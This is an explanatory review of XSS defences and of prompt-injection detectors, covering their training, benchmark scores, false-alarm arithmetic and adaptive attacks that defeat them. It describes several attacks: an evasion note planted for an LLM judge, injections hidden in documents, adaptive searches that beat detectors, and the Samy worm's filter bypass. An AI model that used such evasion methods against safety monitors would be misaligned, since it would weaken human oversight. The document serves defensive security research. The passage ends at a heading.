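Thomas Sepez, a security engineer at Google, announced the removal on 15 July 2019. Sepez (2019), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, gave five reasons, each a single line long:

1. There were many bypasses. Besides those that Stock and colleagues had found, Braun cites research from 2017 on the ready-made JavaScript frameworks that many sites use. These frameworks can turn harmless-looking page code into a running script, and the researchers easily bypassed the Auditor in 13 of the 16 they tested.
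2. The filter prevented some legitimate sites from working. Chromium mentions online page editors, which have good reason to send script from one page to another. Their developers had to disguise the script in transit or turn the filter off.
3. Once the filter had detected something, there was nothing good to do about it. Google had tried both altering the page and blocking it, and attackers had exploited both.
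4. The filter introduced leaks of information between sites.
5. Fixing all of those leaks had proved difficult.

Only the first of these is about attacks that the filter missed. The others would have remained even if the Auditor had recognised every reflected attack, because it would still have reacted to copies of a site's own code. West approved the removal the next day, citing the leaks, and added that he wished they could have made the filter work.

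Google's security team had already proposed retiring the Auditor, but according to Braun the separate team responsible for Chrome's security dismissed the idea. During that debate in 2018, Vela Nava wrote, "We haven't found any evidence the XSSAuditor stops any XSS" (quoted in Security Boulevard, *Google plans to remove XSS Auditor used for detecting XSS vulnerabilities*, 2019). He explained that over the previous three months his team had examined every internal XSS bug that triggered the Auditor and had found a bypass for all of them.

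Vela Nava did not say how many bugs the survey covered. The people looking for bypasses were specialists, and they examined bugs known to Google rather than attacks on the public. The survey shows that a capable attacker who had found one of these bugs could have exploited it despite the filter, but not how many less capable attackers gave up when their first attempt failed.

Vela Nava also complained that his team found it hard to persuade developers to fix a vulnerability "even when the browser says the attack was stopped". The Auditor's designers had intended it as a second line of defence, but some developers were treating it as a reason to leave their own code vulnerable.

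### Users of sites that nobody repairs

Some people in web security thought Google was removing something useful. In *Why Was the XSSAudit Feature Removed in Chrome?*, windshock (2019) wrote that the Auditor was a real nuisance to attackers, who could bypass it only in very unusual circumstances. Content Security Policy, the recommended alternative, required a lot of work from each website and was only a supplementary defence. Windshock argued that the filter had been useful to nearly everyone except browser makers, who had to maintain it, and suspected that corporate interests lay behind its removal.

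The claim about unusual circumstances is hard to reconcile with the tests by Stock and colleagues or with Google's own survey. Windshock also treats bypasses as the only reason for the removal, but Sepez gave four others. The point about the alternative is fair, however. Helme had raised it a year earlier in *Edge to remove XSS Auditor*, when Microsoft assured customers that Content Security Policy would keep them protected. A policy protects visitors only if the site adopts one, and Helme doubted that enough sites had.

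The browser filter's main appeal was that it required no changes to the website. Bates and colleagues wanted to protect people who used sites that might never fix their vulnerabilities, and their own sample included many such sites. Excluding dead links and false reports, 232 of the 330 entries were genuine vulnerabilities on sites that still responded. Although all 232 were on a public list, 145 of them (62.5%) remained unfixed.

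Invicti considers whether the Auditor at least protected such users from attackers without specialist knowledge. Bypasses became harder to find over the years, but researchers published many of them, and an attacker can copy a bypass without being able to invent one. A copied bypass will not work on every vulnerable page, so the filter probably stopped some crude attacks, though nobody in the debate produced a count. Sites could ask Chrome to report each time the filter intervened, but the reports would not distinguish a real attack from a coincidental match.

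Google disabled the Auditor on 5 August 2019, three weeks after the announcement, and removed the code in Chrome 78. Medley's notice to web developers, *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 78*, reduced the five reasons to the leaks and the widely known bypasses.

WebKit's developers kept their copy for two more years, and researchers continued to study the leaks. *XSinator.com* (Knittel, Mainka and colleagues, 2021) automatically tests browsers for dozens of ways one site can learn about another's pages, including one that used the Auditor to detect scripts. In September 2021 the WebKit developer Brent Fulgham announced in *Intent to Remove* that the project would remove the filter as well. He called it a great idea in its day, but said the work of maintaining it now far outweighed its "small (perhaps nonexistent) benefit".

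## Stored XSS and the defences that replaced filtering

Browser filters compared a request with its response, so websites had to block stored XSS themselves. The best-known early failure was in 2005 at MySpace, then the world's most popular social network. MySpace let members decorate their profiles with HTML and used a blocklist to keep scripts out. According to a BetaNews report from the time, quoted in *How to get 1 million MySpace friends*, the site deleted the word "javascript" from whatever members wrote.

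Samy Kamkar, a member with 73 friends, got around this by splitting the word up. MySpace's filter no longer recognised it, but Internet Explorer rejoined the pieces and ran the script (ilia.ws, 2005). Kamkar saved the script in his profile. According to O'Reilly's *Cross-Site Scripting*, whenever a logged-in member viewed his profile, the script made that member Kamkar's friend and added a line to the member's profile calling Samy a hero. It then copied itself into the member's profile, where it could infect the next visitor.

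The worm began spreading on 4 October 2005. In an interview quoted in Computerworld's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity*, Kamkar recalled 200 friend requests after eight hours, 2,000 a few hours later and 200,000 a few hours after that. The total passed one million within a day. MySpace had just over 32 million users, according to the security firm WhiteHat's paper *XSS Worms & Viruses* (2007), so the worm altered roughly one profile in 30.

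Viewing a friend's profile was enough to run the script, without clicking a suspicious link. MySpace's filter checked the script but let it through because it parsed the text differently from the browser. Attackers later used the same kind of mismatch to bypass Internet Explorer's filter.

### Parsing the markup and rebuilding it

MySpace could have stopped the worm by encoding everything its members wrote, but their headings and bold text would then have appeared as raw tags. Any site that accepts formatted text has this problem, and webmail has it worst, because anyone can send an e-mail written in HTML. These sites need to let some markup through and keep scripts out. The usual tool is a parsing sanitizer, which runs on the site's server and works in three steps:

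1. It parses the HTML into a tree of elements, much as a browser would.
2. It keeps the elements and attributes on an allowlist, such as paragraphs, bold text and links to ordinary web addresses, and drops everything else.
3. It writes new HTML from what is left.

MySpace's blocklist had to cover every way of writing a forbidden word. A sanitizer instead removes anything that isn't explicitly permitted, so an attacker has to build the attack entirely from permitted parts. In *mXSS Attacks* (2013), Heiderich, Schwenk and colleagues wrote that ordinary scripts had almost no chance of getting past a good sanitizer such as HTML Purifier. But they had found a way in using content that contained no script when the sanitizer checked it.

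The trouble started after the content reached the browser. A webmail page's own JavaScript often reads part of the page back as text and inserts it somewhere else. For example, clicking "Reply" can copy the original message into the editing box this way. When a browser turned its tree back into text, it wrote its own version of the HTML, which might leave out quotation marks that seemed unnecessary or decode characters that the sender had encoded. This version usually meant the same thing as the original, but sometimes harmless text became a running script when the browser parsed it again. Heiderich and colleagues named this mutation XSS.

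The first sign of it was a user's complaint in 2006 about a browser's print preview. A year later Yosuke Hasegawa, who later found one of the early bypasses of the IE8 filter, showed that the bug allowed XSS. Heiderich and colleagues then found six more kinds of the bug, and between them the seven affected Internet Explorer, Firefox and Chrome. The researchers stored working attacks in Yahoo! Mail, Rediff Mail, OpenExchange, Zimbra and Roundcube, and they listed Microsoft's Hotmail among the vulnerable services. Every sanitizer they tested was vulnerable at the time.

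They could not say how many other websites were at risk. About a third of the 10,000 most popular sites used the kind of code that triggers a mutation, but that code is dangerous only when it handles content from outsiders.

The damage occurred after the sanitizer had finished its work. To prevent it completely, a sanitizer would have had to simulate how each family of browsers would rewrite the content, without breaking harmless messages. Some developers added rules for the known mutations, but most sanitizers still had no defence when the paper appeared. Heiderich and colleagues put more effort into alerting browser makers, and several of their bug reports led to browser changes. They also wrote an 820-byte script that sites could add to their pages to bypass the browser's faulty rewriting. Browser makers were still working on the problem twelve years later. web.dev's *New to the web platform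 in June* (2025) reports that Chrome 138 and Firefox 140 changed how they write HTML back out, to prevent attacks of this type.

### Sanitizers that developers write themselves

For a long time browsers had no built-in sanitizer that a page's own JavaScript could use. Developers could add a library, but many wrote a few lines of their own instead. In 2022 Klein, Barber and colleagues, in *Hand Sanitizers in the Wild*, measured how well these home-made sanitizers worked. (The lead author is David Klein, not the Amit Klein who described DOM-based XSS.)

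The researchers visited the 20,000 most popular websites with a modified version of Firefox that tracked text from the page's address and recorded everything the site's code did to it before passing it to a function that could run it. They used these records to model each sanitizer and calculate whether any input could still be dangerous after passing through it. If so, their program generated an attack and tried it in the browser.

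They found 705 different sanitizers on 1,415 domains. About 88 of them (12.5%) were insecure, and the program produced a working attack for 51.3% of those. The insecure sanitizers were spread across sites from the most popular to the least.

Klein and colleagues arrived at one in eight by judging each sanitizer only in the place where they found it. Most would not have been safe in a slightly different place. For example, a function that encodes only double quotation marks protects text between double quotation marks but not text between single ones. JavaScript's replace command, in its basic form, changes only the first match, so a developer who tests it on a single character will think it works.

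### Encoding by default

The right encoding also depends on where the text will appear, so a site should encode text when it builds the page. The code that saves a new member's name can't determine how to encode it, because the name might later appear in a heading, a link or an e-mail. In MITRE's sign-up form example, the site would have been safe if the page listing its users had encoded each name, whatever the form had accepted. Encoding at output treats stored and reflected text the same way, and harmless names the same way as attacks.

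Developers can forget to encode untrusted text. A large site may insert such text in hundreds of places, and a single omission can be enough for an attacker. Many template systems therefore encode by default whatever goes into the gaps in a template, which is a page with spaces left for content. The better systems use the surrounding markup to work out whether a gap is in a paragraph or a link, and choose the encoding to suit. Developers have to ask explicitly to insert raw HTML.

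Google described its version of this in a submission to NIST. Its application framework keeps improperly encoded data out of any place where it could run. Developers can override the rule only in clearly labelled blocks of code, which a specialist has to review.

Default encoding has two main gaps. It doesn't work for formatted text, which still needs a sanitizer, and a server-side template can't encode HTML that the page's JavaScript builds later in the browser.

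### Telling the browser which scripts to run

Content Security Policy, which both Microsoft and Google recommended when they removed their filters, is designed on the assumption that some injected scripts will reach the page. The site sends a policy with each page, and the browser enforces it. Early policies listed the addresses from which a page could load scripts. In a stricter kind, the server labels its own scripts with a random value that changes every time it sends the page, and the browser runs only scripts with the current value. An attacker who saved a script in the site's database earlier could not have known that value, so the browser can block the script without examining what it does.

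A policy does not fix the underlying vulnerability, and many policies provide very little protection. Klein and colleagues cite several studies in which sites often had no policy, or had one that was trivially insecure in 95% of cases. For example, a policy that allows any script written directly into the page will also allow an injected one.

*Trusted Types* (Kotowicz, 2021), a report on Google's own work, explains why the method is also a poor fit for DOM-based XSS. In a DOM-based attack, a script that the policy has approved reads the attacker's text and runs it as code. JavaScript's eval function runs any text it receives in this way. In one group of web applications that Kotowicz cites, 70% used eval in their own code and 78% used it through code from other companies, so policies usually have to permit it.

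Firefox's developers, who had led the work on Content Security Policy since 2009, came to share Helme's doubts about its adoption. Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026) says the standard never spread widely enough to protect the web's many smaller sites, because it requires major changes to existing pages and constant review by experts.

### Refusing unsafe code

Google's engineers went further and tried to stop developers from writing the vulnerable code. *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Wang, Bangert and Kern) describes how they changed the company's compilers, the programs that prepare code for release, to reject any code that passes plain text to a browser function that might run it. Developers must instead supply a value of a special type. Only a few approved functions can create one, and they encode or check the text first.

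In one heavily developed Google product, people found ten DOM-based XSS bugs in the year before the change, two in the year when the team was adopting it, and one in the year after. This is a small sample with no comparison group, from a team unusually keen on secure coding. Across the company, DOM-based XSS also made up a shrinking share of the serious vulnerabilities that outsiders reported to Google from early 2018, and a growing share of the remaining XSS bugs came from old code exempt from the rule. Wang and colleagues accept that other security measures may have contributed to the overall decline, but the shift towards old code is harder to explain that way.

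Trusted Types builds the same rule into the browser. Around 60 browser functions can turn text into a running script. When a site turns Trusted Types on, the browser refuses plain text at all of them and accepts only values that have passed through a "policy", a short piece of code in which the site's developers decide how to make text safe. If a developer forgets to use a policy, the feature fails instead of opening a security hole. Reviewers looking for DOM-based XSS can also concentrate on the policies instead of reading the whole application.

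Google introduced Trusted Types in Chrome 83. *Towards native security defenses for the web ecosystem* (Janc and Weichselbaum, 2020) announced that Google was starting to deploy it across its own services alongside Content Security Policy. By July 2021 more than 130 services enforced it. Kotowicz reports that Google had seen no DOM-based XSS in any application that had adopted Trusted Types. Google pays outsiders who report such bugs, so people were probably looking for them.

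Kotowicz also reviewed confirmed DOM-based bugs that outsiders had reported to Google, and estimated that Trusted Types would have prevented at least 61% of them. The others came from faulty sanitizers, the design of an older framework called AngularJS, and old code that Google had exempted. Bentkowski, an outside researcher, similarly noted in PortSwigger's *Internal deployment has nullified elusive, complex threat since 2019* that a policy can contain a mistake or rely on a sanitizer that somebody knows how to bypass.

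Some applications take more work to convert than others. An automated check found 108 violations of the rules in the nearly one million lines of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, and three-quarters of them were trivial to fix. Jun Kokatsu of Microsoft, who converted some of Chromium's internal pages, found the work "much better than writing a tool to detect potential XSS", by which he meant a tool that looks for bugs in source code. Facebook had a harder time, and early tests on its main application turned up a long tail of violations.

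A 2021 survey of the public web found only a small number of sites outside Google using Trusted Types, though it could not include pages that require a login. Other browsers were slow to add support. The Can I use page *Trusted Types for DOM manipulation* lists Safari 26 as the first Safari version to support it. Mozilla says Firefox has supported it since version 148, released in February 2026, although Can I use still shows it as off by default in Firefox.

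### XSS today

XSS ranks first in the latest edition of MITRE's annual list, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), as it did the year before. MITRE compiled the list from 39,080 publicly recorded vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025).

This does not contradict Google's results, because the ranking covers everybody's software, including a great deal that nobody has rewritten. Wang and colleagues say that their method takes the least effort in an organisation that keeps all its code in one place, builds it with one set of tools and reviews every change. Most websites do not come from organisations like that.

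First place on the list also doesn't mean that attackers use XSS more than anything else. MITRE counts 7 XSS vulnerabilities in the US government's catalogue of those known to have been exploited, compared with 20 for the ninth-ranked type, which lets attackers run commands on the server.

Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, now wants software makers to eliminate recurring weaknesses at the source instead of leaving defenders to cope with them. The means to do this for XSS exist, and the difficulty is getting people to adopt them.

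### Why sanitizers lasted

Sanitizers are still needed to select which parts of a formatted e-mail to display, because none of these newer defences can do that. Browser makers have started to build sanitizers in, and Firefox 148 was the first browser to ship the standard version, the Sanitizer API. A page passes untrusted HTML to a command called setHTML, and the browser removes anything that could run a script before inserting the rest. In Mozilla's example, the browser keeps a heading and removes an image with code attached to it. Developers can adjust what the command keeps.

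web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* lists support in Chrome and Edge from version 146 and none in Safari. Web Platform DX's *Sanitizer API*, another compatibility table, shows only Firefox.

The design also deals with the weakness behind mutation XSS. Braun points out in *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* that pages normally use a sanitizer library in two steps, cleaning the text and then inserting the result. The browser therefore has to parse the cleaned text again, and may parse it differently from the library. Braun, who had earlier called for the removal of Chrome's filter, helped design a single command that does both steps. The browser cleans the same tree that it is about to display, so it doesn't need a second parse that could produce a different result.

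Browser makers could repair sanitizers in this way because HTML's grammar determines what counts as a script. Wang and colleagues compiled most of their list of dangerous functions from the published specifications. They could not cover every undocumented quirk of every browser, but when a sanitizer interprets markup differently from a browser, developers can find and fix the discrepancy. Developers of prompt-injection detectors have no specification that lists the sentences a language model will treat as instructions.

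The browser filters used the same grammar, and the XSS Auditor even used the browser's own parser. But most web pages contain legitimate scripts, so a filter that found a script still had to guess whether it came from the site or an attacker. An e-mail or a profile page doesn't need its author's scripts, so a sanitizer can remove them all, regardless of their origin or purpose.

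## How prompt-injection detectors work and how they score on known attacks

Ordinary e-mail is full of instructions ("please send me the figures by Friday"), and the user often wants the assistant to act on them. A prompt-injection detector has to pick out the hostile ones, and most detectors learn to do this from examples.

### From labelled examples to an action

Three small detectors that anyone can download work in much the same way: Meta's Prompt Guard 2, one from the security company Protect AI, and *PIGuard*, an academic detector from Li, Liu and colleagues (2025).

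Detectors are trained on texts labeled as attacks or as harmless. For *InjecGuard*, an earlier version of the PIGuard paper, Li and Liu (2024) gathered 15,666 injections and 61,089 harmless texts, almost all from 20 public datasets. Attacks inside spreadsheets, log files and similar formats were scarce, so they had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, write 435 more. Protect AI's *NEW to LLM Guard* describes a collection of more than 300,000 prompts, from which the company removed most jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its own safety training). Meta kept jailbreaks in its training data, which also includes attacks that testers devised against earlier versions of its detector, according to the *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*.

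All three detectors process text with versions of DeBERTa, an encoder from Microsoft. An encoder is a language model that turns text into numbers instead of writing a reply. DeBERTa splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers that depends on both the token and the words around it. The word "ignore" can therefore get different numbers in a question about a software warning than in an order to an assistant. Prompt Guard 2 processes up to 512 tokens at a time, so Meta advises developers to split longer texts into segments and scan each one.

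A final layer converts these numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model over many thousands of labeled examples to bring its scores closer to the labels. In Meta's developer guide *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a friendly greeting scores 0.001 and a blunt order to disregard earlier instructions scores 1.000. A low score means only that the text resembles the harmless training examples more than the attacks, even though the scores look like probabilities.

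If the score is above the threshold, the application takes the action its developer chose, such as blocking the text, warning the user or sending the case to a person. Otherwise it passes the text to the assistant. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger system in which Meta runs Prompt Guard 2. Another component of that system inspects the assistant's reasoning for signs that somebody has redirected it.

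The labels also determine what a detector flags. Prompt Guard 2 is supposed to flag a text only if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions. Its predecessor had a separate label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions by accident, but Meta dropped that label as "too broad to be useful".

### Rules and judges

A blocklist of phrases works well on attacks that use those phrases. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the pattern rules of the open-source tool prompt-shield on 8,276 attacks from three public benchmarks. The rules caught about 92% of explicit overrides, but only 35% to 45% of subtler indirect injections that lacked the usual words. A trained detector instead evaluates the text as a whole.

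A developer can also ask a general language model whether the text contains an injection. A model used this way is usually called a judge. It needs no special training, and the developer can change its criteria by rewriting the question, but it is much slower. Li and Liu measured 7.9 seconds per text for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 15 milliseconds for PIGuard, and GPT-4o's average accuracy was only two percentage points higher.

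A judge's results also depend on how the developer words the question. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested four versions of the question with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on 10,054 texts. Depending on the version, the model caught from 11% to 93% of indirect injections. The version that caught 93% also flagged 91% of one set of harmless e-mails.

A judge may also follow instructions in the text it is supposed to assess. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) took about 210 attacks and added a note to each, addressed to the judge. The judge then missed 31 attacks it had caught before and caught 10 it had missed. With the same note added, Protect AI's detector and Prompt Guard 2 each caught over 100 more attacks, because the note contained the kind of commanding language they react to. Both studies used small open models as judges, and the strongest models of late 2026 may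 do better.

### The makers' scores

The makers tested their detectors on different data, so the rows of this table do not rank them:

| Detector | Test | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | Private set of English jailbreaks | 97.5% | 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | The same set | 88.7% | 1% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training | 99.7% | About 9% |
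| PIGuard (2024 preprint) | Public sets of attacks and harmless texts | 77.4% | 14.3% |

The 9% false-positive rate follows from the accuracy, precision and recall in Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, which does not state the rate itself. The company also reports 99.93% accuracy on its own evaluation set and 95.25% on the 20,000 prompts from other datasets. Errors therefore rose from 7 per 10,000 texts to 475.

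Meta's 97.5% is for jailbreaks that a user types in, from a test set Meta has not published. For injections in the material an assistant works with, Meta used AgentDojo, the benchmark of office-style tasks. It set each detector's threshold so that false alarms reduced the assistant's performance on ordinary tasks by 3%. At that setting, the larger Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks and Protect AI's detector prevented 22.2%. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports the same comparison as attack success rates of 3.3% and 13.7%. Together, the two sets of figures imply that fewer than one attack in five would have worked without a detector.

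### Holding out whole datasets

Developers usually test a detector on data they set aside before training. These texts are new to the detector, but they come from the same collections as the training texts and tend to share their style. Fomin examined how much this similarity inflates the scores, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets included harmful requests and jailbreaks as well as injections.

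Fomin's detectors were not separate encoders but probes, small classifiers that read the internal activity of a larger language model while it processes the text. Fomin first tested the probes in the usual way, then retrained them with one entire dataset left out and tested them on it, repeating this for each dataset.

The results use AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 with whole datasets held out, which means the probe misranked about 88 pairs in 1,000 instead of about 4. The drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points across the four language models in the main comparison.

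One dataset consists of harmless business e-mails from the energy company Enron. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of these e-mails when it had been trained on other Enron e-mails, and 17.4% when it had been trained on none. A company that installs a detector is in the second situation, because the maker won't have trained it on that company's e-mails.

The gap may be partly due to detectors learning to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless texts, so a detector could label their texts correctly just by recognising the source. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a text came from, and it was right 89% of the time. But removing 14 features that looked like such shortcuts barely changed the results, and seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts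 cause it.

The study also tested ready-made detectors. On indirect injections, Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% and flagged 0.4% of harmless texts. Protect AI's detector caught 8% and flagged 4.2%. Deepset's detector caught almost all of them but also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. Fomin's probe caught 66.7% and flagged 6.8%, but it needs access to a language model's internals, which the makers of closed models do not provide.

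*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found a similar drop in models that screen for harmful requests, a related task. The most accurate of ten models scored 91.0% on public test prompts but 33.8% on 145 new ones, while another model lost only 6.5 points. Young suspects that public prompts had leaked into the training data. The new prompts also disguised their requests as business or research, so they may have been harder, which would explain some of the drop.

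### Injections inside documents

Biswas tested Protect AI's detector and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 as an operator might use them. For each one, Biswas set a threshold that flagged 1% of 399 harmless prompts, then kept it fixed while changing the attacks. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed:

| Type of attack | Number of attacks | Protect AI | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
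|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 396 | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Direct injections | 263 | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Scams and misinformation placed in documents | 60 | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Instructions in documents that change how the assistant answers | 150 | 69% | 69% | 97% |

The attacks in the last row tell the assistant, for example, to reply in emoji or in another language. They are harmless in themselves, and many do not explicitly override anything, so passing them may be consistent with Prompt Guard 2's own definition of an attack. Biswas had already excluded embedded instructions that amounted to ordinary requests, because a detector could reasonably pass those. An operator would still want to catch the remaining attacks, because an outsider who can change the form of an answer has some control over the assistant.

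With the same thresholds, the detectors also flagged more than the intended 1% of harmless documents. Of 778 such documents, Protect AI's detector flagged 40%, the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 14.5% and the smaller one flagged 2.7%. When Biswas reset the thresholds to flag 1% of these documents, all three detectors missed at least 96% of the attacks in the last row. The scores of the attacks and the harmless documents were too similar for any threshold to separate them.

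Protect AI's detector gave a set of harmless-sounding instructions an average score of 0.52 alone but 0.07 inside a document. Meaningless padding of the same length did not lower the score, so the sensible text around the instructions caused the drop.

Biswas also used a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, as a judge. It missed 80.5% of the attacks in the last row but flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents. It usually scored attacks higher than harmless documents, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks. This made its failure easier to fix than the encoders' failure.

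To test whether the attacks that detectors missed were too weak to work, Biswas gave the 210 injected documents to two small Qwen models and asked for summaries. About 41% of the injections succeeded against one model and 43% against the other. The attacks that Protect AI's detector and the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed succeeded about as often (38% to 44% of the time) as the ones they caught (37% to 46%). The two detectors missed between 53% and 68% of the attacks that worked.

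There was no sign that the detectors were better at catching the attacks that mattered, though with only 210 attacks, a moderate difference between the two groups could have gone unnoticed. The target models also had no other defence and were far weaker than current assistants, so the success rates may not carry over.

The operator also couldn't have caught the missed attacks by sending doubtful cases to a person, because they didn't look doubtful, with average scores between about 0.001 and 0.007. Biswas acknowledges that any missed attack had to score low because the thresholds were so low, but most scored well below even those thresholds. The tests also used fixed attacks, and attackers who adapt to a detector succeed more often.

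### Harmless text that mentions instructions

"Ignore" is one of the most common words in prompt injections, but people also use it in harmless questions, such as whether to ignore a warning in their code. Li and Liu built a test called NotInject to see how detectors handle harmless sentences that contain such words. They compared word frequencies in attacks and harmless texts to find words typical of attacks, then had software and three people with security expertise filter the list. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words.

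The first Prompt Guard correctly passed 3 of the 339 sentences, or about 1%. Protect AI's detector passed 192, or 57%, which is not much better than random guessing. Biswas later tested Prompt Guard 2 on the same sentences, and the larger version correctly passed 81% and the smaller 87%.

These detectors had partly turned into blocklists. Nobody had given them a list of forbidden words, but they had learned from their examples that a few words usually meant an attack. Li and Liu found the same habit in their own detector and devised a way to reduce it:

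1. They gave the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token that it flagged revealed a bias.
2. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using combinations of the flagged tokens.
3. They added these sentences to the training data and trained the detector again from the beginning.

PIGuard's accuracy on the NotInject sentences rose from 64% to 87%, and its detection of real attacks rose from 76% to 77%. The NotInject test may overstate the benefit, because the same model wrote both the test sentences and the extra training sentences. PIGuard still flagged one in seven of the ordinary harmless texts in the other test sets.

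NotInject tests detectors on deliberately awkward sentences, so its rates don't predict how often a detector would disturb ordinary users. But such sentences are common in security newsletters, software manuals and discussions of prompt injection. *PIShield* (2025), which describes another detector that reads a model's internal activity, says that the detector may flag data containing legitimate instructions, and that the line between harmless and malicious instructions is often ambiguous. Chrome's filter had a similar problem with online page editors.

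### Ten injections in a million items

Meta and Biswas both used a false-positive rate of 1% as a reference point, but when attacks are rare, even that rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an organisation's assistant reads one million e-mails and documents, ten of which contain an injection, and its detector catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. It would correctly flag nine or ten items and wrongly flag about 10,000. The assumed figures are illustrative, and the detection rate is higher than most of the results for indirect injections.

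The detector would catch 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 injections on average. It would also flag 0.01 × 999,990 harmless items, or about 10,000. Somebody who checked every alarm would find roughly one real injection per thousand alarms and, at one minute each, would spend about 167 hours.

Lower false-positive rates change the picture as follows, if the detector can still catch 95% of injections:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
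|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.5 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |

If the people checking the alarms would accept nine false ones for every real one, the detector could wrongly flag about one harmless item in 12,000. For half of the alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000. If attacks were more frequent, the detector could have a higher false-positive rate and still meet these targets. With 1,000 injections in the million items, about 9% of the alarms would be real even with a false-positive rate of 1%.

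The detectors above are far from these rates. Prompt Guard 2 had the lowest false-positive rate of the ready-made detectors in Fomin's test, 0.4%, but would still produce 4,000 false alarms per million items. At the detection rate Fomin measured for indirect injections, it would catch about four of the ten. *PromptShield* (2025) likewise argues that detectors need testing at very low false-positive rates. In that paper's test, the first Prompt Guard at its default threshold caught 22.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless texts, which the researchers doubted any provider would accept.

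Rates this low are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one item in 100,000, a tester would need to run it on about 300,000 harmless items without a single false alarm. The five datasets in Fomin's study that contain only harmless texts have about 41,000 texts in total.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the application does with flagged items. If it blocks them all, nobody has to check the alarms, but 10,000 harmless messages never reach the assistant. It could instead send flagged items to a slower judge, such as GPT-4o. At the speeds Li and Liu measured, handling one text at a time, PIGuard would screen a million items in about four hours, and GPT-4o would check the 10,000 alarms in another 22 hours. Sending everything to GPT-4o would take about three months. The judge could remove many of the false alarms, but it would never see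 the injections the first detector missed.

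## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the detector

Nobody in the tests above rewrote an attack after a detector had caught it, though a real attacker can. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published a study of attacks that adapt in this way. They attacked twelve defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the twelve had attack success rates near zero in their makers' own tests. Four were ordinary detectors, two were detectors built around a secret, and the other six relied on the wording of the prompt or on training the model to resist.

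### A search program and 500 people

The four ordinary detectors were Protect AI's, Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and Model Armor, a proprietary Google product. Each one guarded an assistant in 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. To generate attacks, a search program prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, for candidate texts and tried them on the guarded assistant. It then gave Gemini the results, including the detector's verdict and confidence score, so that Gemini could improve the most promising texts. The program could make up to 800 tries per scenario.

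The table shows the results when the assistant also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success rates are shares of scenarios, and the fixed attack is a standard text that comes with AgentDojo.

| Detector | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median tries before a success | Ordinary tasks the assistant completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
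| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The detectors slowed the search down, though the median excludes scenarios in which the search never succeeded. PIGuard was the most resistant, but it and Protect AI's detector interrupted so much legitimate work that the assistant completed barely half as many ordinary tasks as before. Prompt Guard 2 interfered very little with legitimate work, but it didn't stop much, even of the fixed attack.

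With GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, as the assistant, the fixed attack failed in every scenario, with or without a detector. A static test would therefore have given a perfect score to all four detectors, and the same score to GPT-5 Mini with no detector. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios against GPT-5 Mini alone, 75% with Prompt Guard 2, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. It succeeded in 81% with Protect AI's detector, but the researchers had left out some scenarios there. They also got past several detectors running together, but gave no figures for the combinations.

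More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by writing attacks by hand. They could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them whether a defence was running. Between them, they beat every challenge. The contestants and the search program both attempted 29 of the scenarios. The contestants as a group succeeded in all 29, and the program in 69%. Three people tried all 29, and only one of them did better than the program.

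The contest's other figures are easy to misread because they are shares of submissions. Against an assistant running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no detector and 23.8% with Prompt Guard 2. The difference more likely reflects who took part and how often they submitted than any help the detector gave attackers. The organisers rewarded the shortest working attack, so anyone who found a working attack had a reason to keep submitting variations.

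### Detectors that keep a secret

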